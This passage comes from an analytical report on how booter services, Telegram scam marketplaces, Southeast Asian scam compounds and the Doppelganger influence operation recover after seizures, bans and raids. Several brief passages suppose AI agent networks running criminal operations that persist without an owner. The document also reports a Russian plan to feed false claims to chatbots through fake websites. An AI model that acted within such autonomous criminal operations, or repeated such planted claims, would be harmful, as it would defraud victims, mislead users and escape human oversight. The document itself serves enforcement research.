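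A switch to another crime is even harder to detect. Vu and colleagues found a few operators selling their source code or advertising for programming work, but most of those who quit went quiet. The researchers also observe that communities such as HackForums increasingly focus on fraud and small-scale scams. If a former booter operator took up investment fraud, attack counts would fall even though the public might be worse off. To detect this, researchers would have to track the operators as well as the services, and nobody has done that for the 23 booters that disappeared.

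### Closed drug markets

Online drug markets have also recovered from crackdowns. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied Operation Onymous, a broad police action against such markets. According to Collier and colleagues' summary of that study, the operation reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had a smaller effect on drug consumption and no long-term effect on trade. The smaller fall in consumption suggests that the remaining dealers took over some of the customers of those who left. Collier and colleagues also cite research by Ladegaard in which drug markets' revenue seemed to rise after well-publicised sentences, perhaps because news of a trial makes more people aware of a market.

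Dutch police monitored the server of the market Hansa before closing it. After the authorities seized a larger market, AlphaBay, many of its users moved to Hansa without knowing about the monitoring. Customers learned from Hansa's closure that the next market might be a police trap, which they would not have learned from an ordinary closure. Sellers had reason to be wary, even though they would lose their reputation with buyers if they moved under a new name.

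The NCA borrowed the idea in 2022 by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered. Vu and colleagues counted 7,001 visits in two months. On their busiest day, the fake sites drew about a third as many visits as all the seized and returned booters combined, but interest faded after about a week. The NCA wanted customers to distrust every booter, and the researchers found forum users warning one another about NCA traps. They could not separate the effect of that distrust on attacks from the effect of the seizures.

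### The Telegram marketplaces after May 2025

Scam networks buy many of their supplies from "guarantee" marketplaces on the messaging service Telegram. Vendors offer stolen personal data, money laundering and ready-made fake investment sites. The marketplace guarantees sales by holding the buyer's payment until the vendor delivers. Customers pay in USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. USDT transactions are public, so blockchain analysis firms can identify a marketplace's wallets and add up what they receive.

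In May 2025 Telegram banned thousands of channels belonging to two of these marketplaces, Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee. Huione, which had handled about $27 billion, disappeared on 13 May. The analysis firm Elliptic found that Huione's incoming payments fell almost to zero, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* (2025). By 23 June, payments into a rival, Tudou Guarantee, matched Huione's former volume.

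Huione had prepared for Telegram's ban by acquiring 30% of Tudou, another marketplace on Telegram, in December 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* (2026) reports that Huione directed its merchants there. Many Tudou vendors also kept their money with Huione Pay, the group's payments arm. The ban ended the Huione marketplace's brand, but TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services Landscape* reports that Huione Pay's volume rose by 50% after the ban and later settled about 10% above its old level. Xinbi, which was also banned, returned to Telegram, and its daily inflows rose by 90%.

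*Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that Tudou and Xinbi were together handling nearly $2 billion a month, more than the Telegram markets had ever handled. Telegram did not keep up its bans, so this doesn't prove that bans are useless. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson says in The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace Halts Telegram Transactions After Processing Over $12 Billion* (2026) that Telegram stopped acting against these marketplaces after closing Huione. The marketplaces had no need to move to another messaging service.

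Tudou stopped trading through its public Telegram groups in January 2026. On 6 January the authorities arrested Chen Zhi, the Prince Group chairman, and extradited him to China, and activity in Tudou's main administrative wallets dropped suddenly over the following days. Elliptic infers from the timing that the events are connected. If it is right, the arrest of one powerful man achieved what a ban on thousands of channels had not. But Tudou's gambling business continued, and Elliptic expected the merchants to move to dozens of other marketplaces.

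On 9 September 2026, the United States sanctioned Xinbi, obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels and took $52.8 million from 52 wallets, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). Britain had sanctioned it in March. The US Treasury puts the marketplace's lifetime transactions at over $24 billion. At the rate Wired reported, Tudou and Xinbi together had handled more than the seized amount every day. A marketplace that mainly passes other people's money along may never hold much that a government can seize, so losing its channels could matter more than losing funds. Huione's merchants moved to Tudou immediately after the ban, so a drop in Xinbi's own payments would not show that its customers had stopped trading.

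Firms that measure trade from blockchain data can count payments only into wallets they have identified, so when merchants move to a new marketplace, measured trade may fall even if actual trade does not. The firms' totals also include some payments unrelated to fraud, because vendors also offer services such as pregnancy surrogacy. The findings about Huione are more reliable than most because the payments that disappeared from one marketplace reappeared at another whose wallets the firms had already identified.

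### Why some effects lasted

In this evidence, the most lasting fall in use followed the United States' sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, which removed none of the service's code. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot match deposits with withdrawals. It runs on several blockchains, and its core code cannot be altered. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that weekly deposits and withdrawals fell by more than 90% within a month on all three blockchains studied, and had not recovered even after the government partly lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

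The paper attributes this to lost liquidity and confidence. That is plausible because a mixer hides each user among the others, so each departure makes it less useful to those who stay. However, the paper has no comparison group, and users who moved to another mixer would look as if they had stopped using mixers. The case still shows that a program may lose nearly all its users even if nobody can delete it.

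Trust also helps to explain why booters lost their visitors while Huione's merchants kept trading. After a seizure, a booter's customers had to find a new address, often through a Telegram channel, and decide whether the new site was genuine. Huione told its merchants where to go and owned part of the service they moved to. An operation can survive losing its address if it has a trusted way to redirect its customers. The effect of HackForums' ban on booters lasted longer than that of most measures, perhaps because the ban removed the place where customers compared booters and learned which ones worked.

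Fear of prosecution is harder to assess. Collier and colleagues doubt that booter customers weighed the risk of prison. They think the advertisements worked by correcting a widespread belief that buying an attack was effectively legal. People who run scam compounds know they are breaking the law, so the result probably doesn't apply to organised fraud. Vu and colleagues do find signs of fear among booter operators, including a message posted the day after the first seizures that described the income as risky and predicted further police action.

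Seizures seem to do the least damage when police take something cheap to replace. A domain costs a few dollars, and some operators kept spares. Losing a payment method does more damage. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even then, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators. Losing a shared supplier can also do more damage. The Webstresser seizure seems to have taken down several smaller booters that were reselling its attacks. AI agents that all depend on one model provider would be in a similar position.

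An agent operation would probably replace a lost domain faster than a person could, but this would help it little. The booters that came back within a day still lost most of their visitors, and even if they had come back within a minute, customers would not have known where to look or whether to trust what they found. An agent's advantage would be persistence. Many of the 23 booters that never returned presumably stopped because their owners decided the business was no longer worth the risk, and if an agent operation's launcher had walked away, there would be no owner to make that decision.

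## Case reports on scam compounds after raids and arrests

Researchers had a list of the booter sites the FBI seized and could check each one afterwards. Nobody has a similar list for scam compounds, or a weekly count of their victims. The evidence comes from court papers, survivors, police announcements and news reports, and it covers a small part of a very large industry. The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), filed against Prince Group's bitcoin, cites estimates that more than 350,000 people work in online crime in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar and that scam syndicates take in $50–75 billion a year.

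### Raids on the Myanmar border

In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds on the Thai border, and many of its workers fled into Thailand. Myanmar's military leaders had vowed to wipe out the scam centres, but six months after the raid, The Star reported that the centres had persisted (*US charges two Chinese nationals with managing cyberscam compound in Myanmar*, 2026).

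Court papers show more clearly what managers do after losing a compound. In November 2025 an ethnic armed group, the Karen National Liberation Army, seized Shunda Park, another compound near the border. FBI agents went to Thailand, searched thousands of the compound's phones and hard drives, and interviewed dozens of former workers. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the resulting charges against two managers, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie. Prosecutors allege that after the seizure they moved to a compound in Cambodia and tried to continue the same fraud there. Early in 2026 they decided to return to Myanmar through Thailand, where police arrested them on immigration charges.

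If the allegations are true, Huang and Jiang did not give up after losing Shunda. They even moved to Cambodia during that country's largest campaign against scam compounds. But they didn't stay long, and the police caught them because they had to cross a border in person.

The people running Tai Chang, another group of scam centres in Myanmar, had less trouble replacing what they lost. After American investigators seized the domain of one of their fake investment sites, the scammers launched another that looked and worked much like it. By April 2026, investigators had seized that one too. Losing a domain probably hurts an investment fraudster less than someone running a booter, because the fraudster is already talking to his victims and can send them the new link.

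### Prince Group's money and its chairman

The American case against Prince Group, made public in the same month as the KK Park raid, targeted the group's money and its chairman, Chen Zhi. The complaint concerns about 127,271 bitcoin, worth $15 billion, that the United States already had in custody. The coins had been in wallets Chen controlled in December 2020. Prosecutors allege that the fraud was still going on without the bitcoin.

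The group's income may explain how it carried on. According to the US Department of Justice, one of Chen's associates boasted that in 2018 the group was earning more than $30 million a day from investment fraud and related business. At that rate, it would have taken about 500 days to bring in $15 billion. The figure is unaudited and may be exaggerated, and much of the income would have gone on wages, bribes and laundering fees. But a business with anything like that income could pay its monthly bills without touching its reserves.

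Asia Sentinel's *US $15 Billion Crackdown on Cambodian Scams* lists Jin Bei Group, Golden Fortune Resorts World and a cryptocurrency platform among the targets of Britain's accompanying sanctions, and it links the first two to scam compounds.

Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. According to the complaint, other people did much of the daily management. One associate handled the gambling payroll, another helped oversee the construction of a compound, and a third dealt with the police. But Chen personally kept the recovery phrases for the bitcoin wallets, the profit records and the bribe ledgers, and his associates asked him what to do about thefts and beatings. His arrest therefore probably harmed the group's finances and discipline more than the work on any one floor of a compound. Tudou, a marketplace that laundered scam proceeds, slowed down within days, but it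 was a supplier, so its slowdown doesn't show how Prince Group's own compounds fared.

### Cambodia's campaign and the count of 86

Prime Minister Hun Manet began the Cambodian campaign in July 2025 with a nine-point order to provincial officials, police, courts and the gambling regulator. The government later reported that it had deported 13,039 foreigners, charged 1,089 suspects and closed over 250 scam centres. In February 2026 the minister in charge, Chhay Sinarith, said that online scamming had fallen by half and that the problem would be resolved by April, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). In late August the government announced that "there are currently no online scam compounds remaining in the country" (quoted in Le, *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, 2026).

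The most detailed independent check is Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), which covers July 2025 to April 2026. Amnesty counts a place as a scamming compound if it concludes that online scamming or gambling probably goes on there and that criminals confine or otherwise abuse the workers. Its researchers found sites through victims, witnesses and rescue groups, confirmed the locations with photographs and satellite images, and looked for walls, cameras and guards. They also interviewed 73 survivors, who between them had been in 20 compounds during the campaign.

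Amnesty had identified 53 compounds by June 2025 and 86 by April 2026. The total is cumulative and covers every compound that Amnesty has confirmed was operating at some point between 2022 and 2026, including those that have since closed. Some of the 33 additions may have opened during the crackdown and others may be older sites that Amnesty had missed, but the total doesn't separate them. The number of working compounds could have fallen sharply during the crackdown while Amnesty's count rose by more than 60%. The Straits Times describes the 86 as "operating across Cambodia as of April", but Amnesty's method can't show that all of them were still open then.

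Amnesty found evidence of state action at only 24 of the 86 compounds (28%). It counted any case in which police or other officials entered a compound to rescue someone, make an arrest or investigate, even if they achieved nothing. Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026), the press release for the report, says that more than 70% of the compounds "appear to have been bypassed". This treats a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing happened, although the report says police probably visited some sites without publicity.

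The 24 compounds also do not directly contradict the government's figure of more than 250 centres. The government may have counted flats and small offices that Amnesty never identified, but it has published too few addresses for outsiders to check. Four journalists were arrested or continued to face charges during the campaign, which has also made independent checking harder.

The clearest evidence of survival comes from three of the 24 compounds, where survivors' testimony and rescue records showed that criminals were still confining people after the authorities had investigated. The true number may be higher, because Amnesty had no complete record of what happened at the other 21.

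Amnesty's fieldwork can't show whether the government's August claim was true. Its researchers visited 75 of the compounds between June and December 2025, before most of the large releases of workers, and its research ended four months before the claim. There is less evidence from later. On 22 September 2026, less than four weeks after the claim was reported, the Phnom Penh police let journalists try out image-altering AI software after an operation against scam centres in the city, according to a photograph caption in Le's article. The claim could still be true in a narrow sense if those centres were in ordinary buildings and not guarded compounds, but it would then be a poor guide to how much fraud continued.

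### What the crackdowns achieved

Amnesty International documented mass releases or escapes at 16 compounds between December 2025 and April 2026, and estimates that thousands of people left, possibly many more. It thinks the campaign probably helped them leave. At seven compounds, however, nobody reported seeing police when people left, and there was no other sign of state action. The authorities also arrested several well-known gang leaders, emptied buildings, and seized phones, computers and satellite internet terminals.

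For a person held by force, release is a large benefit even if the network moves elsewhere, and a count of surviving networks would not include it. But the government did little for those who got out. None of the 73 survivors told Amnesty that officials had recognised them as trafficking victims. As of April 2026, press reports described only one shelter in the country that accepted people from scam compounds, with room for 100. Others slept on the streets or went into immigration detention, and some borrowed money to pay visa overstay fees.

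This treatment also helps the networks, because workers who are freed in a raid but cannot get home become a supply of trained staff for other compounds. A stranded worker with no money or passport may already know how to run an investment fraud that takes weeks of conversation. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work for the American aid agency in Cambodia, told Le that owners and managers were trying to recruit these workers and that some were considering the offers. Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told Bloomberg that others had ended up in new compounds against their will.

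American investigators have concentrated on the money. By 24 November 2026 they had restrained about $1.08 billion in cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force*, the page of a unit formed a year earlier. Restrained funds cannot be moved while the authorities seek forfeiture. The sum is around 2% of the estimated annual revenue of the region's scam syndicates. Those estimates are rough, and the money may matter a great deal to the people who lost the use of it, but losses on that scale are unlikely to bankrupt the industry.

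Loss figures are not yet much help in judging the crackdowns. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, up 46% from 2023, and more than $7.2 billion in 2025, up another 24%. Growth slowed, but most of the crackdowns came in late 2025 or in 2026, so their effects would barely show in these figures.

### Madagascar, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and smaller units

Reports of displacement now come from several continents, but the strength of the evidence linking these cases to the closed compounds varies considerably.

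| Country | What authorities or researchers found | Link to Cambodia or Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 13 compounds, closed in August and September 2026 | Travel records, and workers who say that their bosses moved them from Cambodia |
| Vietnam | A hotel rented from June 2026 for romance scams, with 89 people charged | Police say the equipment and data came from Cambodia |
| Sri Lanka | More than 1,000 foreigners arrested between January and May 2026 | The opinion of authorities and researchers |
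| Pakistan | A job advertisement from October 2026 | It appeared in a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia |

The Madagascar case is the best documented. *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates*, a Justice Department announcement reprinted by Alaska Native News, describes charges against six people. The alleged leader, a Malaysian named Chui Kok Wa, ran a scheme in which workers posed as beautiful women on dating sites and persuaded people to connect their cryptocurrency wallets to fraudulent websites. The FBI traced about 800 American victims. Prosecutors say the group opened compounds in Madagascar in early 2025, "likely" after police action in Cambodia.

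If that date is right, Cambodia's campaign, which began only in July, didn't cause the move. Earlier raids may have caused it, or the group may have been expanding. Chui first arrived in Madagascar in 2024, according to a police chief quoted in Arab News' *Scam centers relocated from Cambodia operate in Madagascar*. The campaign better explains the case of three Brazilian workers in the same report. They told the FBI that they had worked in a Cambodian compound before going to one in Madagascar's capital in May 2026, partly because of police activity and partly because of the fighting between Cambodia and Thailand. Displaced workers did therefore go to Madagascar, but scammers had begun to settle there earlier.

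The raids led to nearly 400 arrests, according to Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Seizes Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace*. Arab News mentions about $52 million in seized cryptocurrency alongside them, but the American announcement says only that the money was involved in laundering scam proceeds and was restrained in one day. It does not link the money to the compounds in Madagascar.

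It is unclear what the arrests will achieve. Madagascar's justice ministry says it extradited 148 Chinese nationals to China. American prosecutors complain that Madagascar sent many suspects to China before their investigation was complete, and that they had trouble interviewing the people involved. Fifteen employees who say Chui trafficked and abused them are believed to be in jail in Madagascar. Eleven Chinese suspects, arrested separately, walked out of a jail there in August, a scandal in which the head of the prison service is allegedly implicated.

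The evidence from Sri Lanka and Pakistan is much weaker. Arrests in Sri Lanka rose, but arrests depend on police effort as well as the number of scammers. Researchers give plausible reasons for a move there, including relaxed visa rules and good telecommunications. The Pakistan advertisement offered a "model" $4,000–5,000 a month to work from nine in the evening to nine in the morning. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements, told Le that these are typical signs of a job making video calls for romance scams. The advertisement shows that somebody wanted to hire in Pakistan, but not that an operation had moved there from Cambodia.

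Many operators seem to have stayed in Cambodia and moved into hotels, restaurants and flats. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, sees signs that compounds are splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. A small unit is harder to find, and a raid on it removes fewer people. Similarly, in the Camorra simulation, groups that kept their members apart were more likely to survive heavy arrests.

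Organisers working from small units such as rented flats cannot easily imprison hundreds of people, so they may have to rely more on workers who come willingly and expect to be paid. Le reports that voluntary applicants are increasingly filling the jobs. This could reduce slavery in the industry even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

### Networks that nobody saw end

These cases make survival look more common than it probably is, because networks that continue attract more attention than networks that stop. Prosecutors wrote about Huang and Jiang because the two men tried again. A manager who left the business would appear in no court papers and post no job advertisements. This bias could be large. Of 48 seized booters, 23 disappeared, and a reporter who looked only for those advertising again would have missed them. Scam networks may fail more or less often than booters, but the published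 cases are not enough to estimate the rate.

The cases also can't show what would have happened without the raids. Criminals were already moving into Africa before the Cambodian campaign, and a profitable industry would probably have kept expanding there anyway. But more compounds might also have opened in Cambodia if the government hadn't intervened. The reports of new centres abroad therefore can't show whether the campaign reduced the total amount of fraud or only moved it.

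Cambodia could resolve part of the uncertainty by publishing the addresses of the 250 centres it claims to have closed. Researchers could then revisit all of them, as Vu and colleagues revisited booters, and count how many had reopened. They would still need to trace the managers to find out how many had started again elsewhere.

### How a network rebuilds

No published case follows one network through a complete recovery. Put together, though, the court papers and survivors' accounts give a fairly clear sequence.

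Managers often start moving people before the police arrive. Amnesty International describes a young East African woman it calls Winta. Her bosses held her in a compound in southern Cambodia that the authorities had investigated in August 2022. In early 2026 the managers told her and others to get into a car because the police were coming. A car with military number plates led them across the country to another compound near the Thai border. Amnesty found at least four instances of managers moving people to avoid the police, probably after a warning. Some managers may have guessed that a raid was coming, since the campaign was public knowledge, but they would not usually have known which day to leave. Moving people before a raid requires an informant close to the police and somebody at the compound to organise it.

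The managers and the money then have to get away. Le quotes Taylor as saying that the campaign closed buildings and arrested forced labourers but left the vast majority of the bosses alone. Cryptocurrency can cross a border without anyone carrying it, and a manager can carry much of what he knows on a phone. Investigators found that Chui's phones held employment contracts, conversation scripts, a staff list with salaries and disciplinary records, and the employees' wallet addresses. The managers themselves must still travel, which is how Thai police caught Huang and Jiang.

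Scam operations start replacing lost workers online. Analysts at the Humanity Research Consultancy, a British organisation that studies the industry, have seen more people posting CVs on Telegram that list the languages they speak, the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have led. Some Ugandans who had returned home from compounds in Southeast Asia fell into debt, and Chinese bosses then recruited them for Madagascar with large joining bonuses. Recruiters can work from anywhere, but in most of the reported cases the new staff still had to travel to a workplace. Where the work is forced, the organisers also need guards there.

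The new premises can be ordinary. Chui had set himself up in a villa near Madagascar's capital, and the group in Vietnam rented a hotel. Somebody has to sign the lease, keep the internet connected, feed the staff and deal with the neighbours, so setting up premises ties an operation to a place more clearly than any other step.

Equipment and criminal services are the easiest to replace. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that new operators can buy laundering, stolen data and scripts on Telegram, along with second-hand phones and computers. He estimates that setting up a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, or under $270 a person. The Vietnamese police estimate that the hotel group took nearly $2 million, or about $22,000 for each of the 89 people charged. Even if rent and wages made the real starting cost ten times higher, one moderately successful period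 of fraud would pay for several new starts. This is one reason confiscating phones and computers does little lasting damage.

The last requirement is protection from law enforcement. Prince Group's alleged bribes for advance word of raids were part of much larger spending. Prosecutors say that Chen kept a ledger recording hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases, and that one associate bought a foreign official a yacht worth more than $3 million. The same associate boasted that when police cracked down on the compounds, nothing happened to Prince Group. In Myanmar, armed groups protect the compounds. According to a US Department of Justice affidavit, a company linked to Chinese organised crime worked with one such group, the DKBA, and others to develop scam centres.

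Survivors also say that compounds were protected during the Cambodian campaign. Several told Amnesty International that police regularly visited one compound to drink coffee with the managers and remove dead bodies, but no arrests followed there. In December 2025 and January 2026, during the campaign, the gambling regulator approved plans for at least 16 casinos that Amnesty International links directly to known compounds.

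Protection is likely to be one of the main causes of survival, at least for large compounds, which are difficult to hide from local officials. Police may also lack the staff or skill to investigate a large fraud network, but that would not explain the warnings, and a warning lets the managers, money and workers escape together. However, many of the collusion claims rest on what managers said in front of their captives, and nobody has compared the survival of protected and unprotected compounds.

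Operators without official protection have to hide. The group in the Vietnamese hotel avoided hiring Vietnamese staff or defrauding Vietnamese victims, so local people had fewer reasons to complain, but police still found the group within about four months. A network of software agents would not need a hotel, guards or interpreters, though it is unclear whether it could get official protection.

Official protection is hard to move to another country because officials usually have little power abroad. It also depends on politics. Amnesty's regional co-director thinks pressure from foreign leaders was probably a main reason for Cambodia's campaign, and the United States sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Kok An, in April 2026 over alleged scam centres. Chen had obtained a diplomatic passport with a senior official's help and, prosecutors allege, boasted of paying China's Ministry of State Security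 for warnings of police action. Cambodia still arrested him and sent him to China.

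## Tracking of influence operations after bans and domain seizures

The people behind Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that imitates Western news sites, work for officials, so they don't need to buy officials' protection, as Prince Group allegedly did. They are also harder to follow than scam bosses. Amnesty could find scam compounds on satellite images, but the only trace of a banned network of fake accounts is newer fake accounts whose owners hide who they are. Every claim that an influence operation survived a takedown therefore depends on someone's judgement that the new accounts belong to the old operators.

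### Linking a new site to an old operation

The United States seized 32 Doppelganger domains on 4 September 2024. A month later, DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, tied 12 new sites to the seized ones in *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024). The new domain names matched the old ones except for the ending. The operators had registered some of them within seconds of one another, and most of the sites were online within 24 hours of the seizure. The new pages carried the same Google Analytics account numbers, which a site's owner uses to count visitors, and still linked to images and articles on the seized domains. Login names such as "author" and "aut01" recurred across the sites.

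Some of these clues are weak. Anyone can register an old domain name with a new ending, and "author" is not a distinctive login. The analytics number is better evidence, but it appears in the page's public code, so anyone who copied the whole page would copy the number too. The timing makes the case convincing, because a copycat would have needed to have the old articles for a dozen sites ready on the day of the seizure and then keep publishing new ones at the old rate.

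In October 2026 a new network appeared on X. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, attributes it to Doppelganger with high confidence in *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), mainly because its methods were similar to Doppelganger's. The accounts amplified one another in a way that Alethea had documented in 2024. Links passed through the same kind of redirect chain, and the imitation sites copied three outlets that Doppelganger had copied before. Two of those sites' domains were also registered seven seconds apart, which suggests a single builder but doesn't show who it was. Alethea acknowledges that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts, cloaking redirects and cloned sites.

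That caveat can greatly affect estimates of how often old operators return. Suppose that 100 deceptive networks appear in a year and that the old operators run 10 of them. A technique associated with those operators appears in nine of their 10 networks and in nine of the other 90. Researchers who rely on it will link 18 networks to the old operators and be wrong about half of them. Requiring a second technique with the same frequencies would reduce the share of wrong links to about one in ten, but only if the two techniques occur independently. If one vendor sells both as a package, the second technique adds no information, and researchers would still attribute 18 networks to the old operators instead of 10.

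Shared targets can mislead as well. In June 2026 DFRLab described two networks, one domestic and one Chinese, working on the same Philippine Facebook pages. An analyst who grouped accounts by target would have treated them as one network. A revised attribution can also join two records and make an operation look older and harder to shut down, even if its behavior hasn't changed. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) has a chapter updating the attribution of a persistent Iranian operation to one known as "Endless Mayfly".

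Leaked internal documents don't always show who ran an operation. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, used hacked correspondence from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger. The agency kept a folder, intended for the Presidential Administration, of press coverage of "the work of the Doppelgänger group". The folder included a made-up story about Ukraine's president buying yachts, which had appeared in English on a site called DC Weekly. But DFRLab's *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) notes that Microsoft attributes this kind of planted story to a separately named campaign, Storm-1516. One organisation may run both campaigns, or the agency may have been taking credit for someone else's work.

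Researchers also miss links, which makes survival look rarer than it is. They would lose track of an operation that changed its names, software and habits all at once. Doppelganger may be known for its persistence partly because its operators carelessly kept reusing names and analytics accounts, which made them easy to recognise.

### Doppelganger from 2022 to 2024

By the spring of 2022, Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of Russia's Presidential Administration, and the political consultant Ilya Gambashidze were discussing a propaganda campaign in the West, according to The Insider, the Russian investigative outlet that obtained the correspondence. The Kremlin launched the campaign that summer in five European countries. Gambashidze oversaw it, and his Social Design Agency created the imitation news sites.

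The first removals came within months. *Πώς η Ρωσία χρησιμοποιούσε πραγματικές συνεντεύξεις δυτικών πολιτικών και απόστρατων στρατιωτικών*, an article in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, gives Meta's early totals. Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), of the research group EU DisinfoLab, list the sanctions up to May 2024.

| Date | Measure | Seen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2022 | Meta removes 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 pages | Meta is still removing accounts in August 2023 |
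| July 2023 | The EU sanctions seven people and five organisations | The network spreads photographs of Star of David graffiti in Paris that autumn |
| March 2024 | The US sanctions two people and two companies | Researchers report more web addresses and advertisements in May |
| September 2024 | The US seizes 32 domains and adds sanctions | Twelve replacement sites appear, most within 24 hours |
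| October 2024 | Britain sanctions the agency, its head and a consultant | Researchers count 959 posts on X in about a month |
| November 2026 | The EU sanctions 24 employees | Too recent to judge |

The right-hand column doesn't show that the measures failed, because nobody knows what the operation would have done without them. Miguel and colleagues found that bans and sanctions slowed content production, and describe the results as "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". They also thought that some measures backfired by prompting the operators to create new assets faster and hide them better.

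They preferred to pursue the imitation domains through the companies and registries that issue domain names. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and the French foreign ministry all won rulings through an international arbitration procedure, and the French registry transferred a fourth domain to *Le Parisien*. This approach works but is slow, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took from September to November 2022 to recover one domain.

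American prosecutors seized 32 domains at once. According to Just Security (2024), they argued that the cloned sites infringed trademarks, and that buying domains from American companies on behalf of sanctioned people broke money-laundering law. The article adds that seizure is practical only where the seller of the domain is in the United States or a partner country. DFRLab found that 11 of the 12 replacement sites used the same American provider, so prosecutors could presumably have seized those too. Their difficulty was speed, since the September seizure came with a 277-page affidavit and a new domain takes seconds to register.

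Twelve replacements are known, so at least 20 of the seized domains have no known successor. The sites that returned published as much as before. By the end of September the largest, Reliable Recent News (RRN), listed more than 31,000 articles. It published most of them in nine or more languages, so the number of distinct articles was probably closer to 3,500.

Doppelganger's websites came back in a day, but its links from X to the imitation articles didn't work again until about the end of November 2024. *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* (Nazari, 2024) describes how Alliance4Europe and its partners monitored the operation's posts on X. They found 959 posts between 3 November and 4 December, 329 of which had no link to a Doppelganger site. The researchers could still recognise these because the accounts shared a posting pattern and had similar profiles. The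 operation's links had led nowhere for several months, and at first they worked again only on phones. The seizure may have caused some of that delay, though Nazari doesn't say so.

The 959 posts were spread unevenly, with about 18 a day in the first week, almost nothing for the next fortnight, over 200 on 24 November and about 62 a day after that. The same researchers had analysed about 1,300 posts from June 2024, before the seizure, so the month's total may have fallen by roughly a quarter. But at the rate of the final ten days, the operation would publish nearly 1,900 posts a month. These figures exclude accounts that had changed their behaviour enough to escape the search.

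### Its condition in 2025 and 2026

Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) was still giving updates on Doppelganger in February 2025. Three months later, someone registered the three imitation domains that Alethea found in use in October 2026. Like some booter owners, the operators kept spare domains, which a seizure order can't cover if nobody has noticed them. Nazari lists two earlier examples, which the operators registered in the weeks before the September seizure and used in late 2024.

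The original sites did worse than they had seemed to in the first month. Many had stopped working by June 2026, according to OFFNews' *Разследване*, a Bulgarian report on an investigation by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Two seemed to be still publishing, on Turkish domains. One was RRN, which had kept its initials but changed its name to the Researchers & Reporters Network. Proto Thema connects the people running the two sites to political circles in Turkey that openly support Putin. The brand has survived, but it isn't clear whether Moscow still pays for it or sympathisers have taken it over.

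The agency had moved on to other methods. Leaked documents dated up to April 2026 describe a "Project 2026" to build imitation encyclopedias, media outlets and think tanks that would feed Russian claims to search engines and chatbots, according to Zaikova, in *Bloomberg: Russia creates network of fake websites to influence AI chatbots*. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. These are a contractor's proposals to its client, so they are likely to be optimistic, but some of the sites did exist. Bloomberg matched 42 of them to historical domain records, and nearly all had been on a single Russian internet address, according to Adevărul's *Războiul informațional al Kremlinului*, a Romanian account of the leak.

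The October 2026 network used the older methods again before elections in the United States, Israel and France. Alethea counted more than 50 accounts posing as Israeli or French people, each of which posted once. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts in replies to popular conversations, without adding text, so that keyword searches would miss them. Alethea estimates that they made 150,000 of these replies in three days. It sampled the amplifying accounts that had ordinary, bare profiles, and every account in the sample was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October. If X suspended them all, the operators could create replacements within a day.

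Alethea sells threat monitoring and so has a commercial reason to find threats, but other sources partly support its findings. American officials told the New York Times that they didn't know of this particular campaign, but that intelligence agencies had seen the network and the Social Design Agency become more active before the midterms. LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Росія активізувала кампанії дезінформації перед проміжними виборами у США* (2026) relays their account. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also has a chapter on Doppelganger's "changing operations". Four years after the launch, the contractor and its state funding were intact, but many of the original websites were gone.

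### Ways of carrying on

Riddell and colleagues, who worked at the security company Mandiant, borrowed the term "persistence mechanism" from hacking, where it means a way of keeping access to a victim's computer. In an influence operation, it covers whatever the operators do to avoid detection and enforcement and keep reaching their audience after exposure, such as changing domains, switching platforms, disguising accounts or denying everything. When the Iranian campaign Enemies of the People returned, its operators claimed on the new site to be "American patriots" and asked for donations in bitcoin, possibly to pass for people out to make money.

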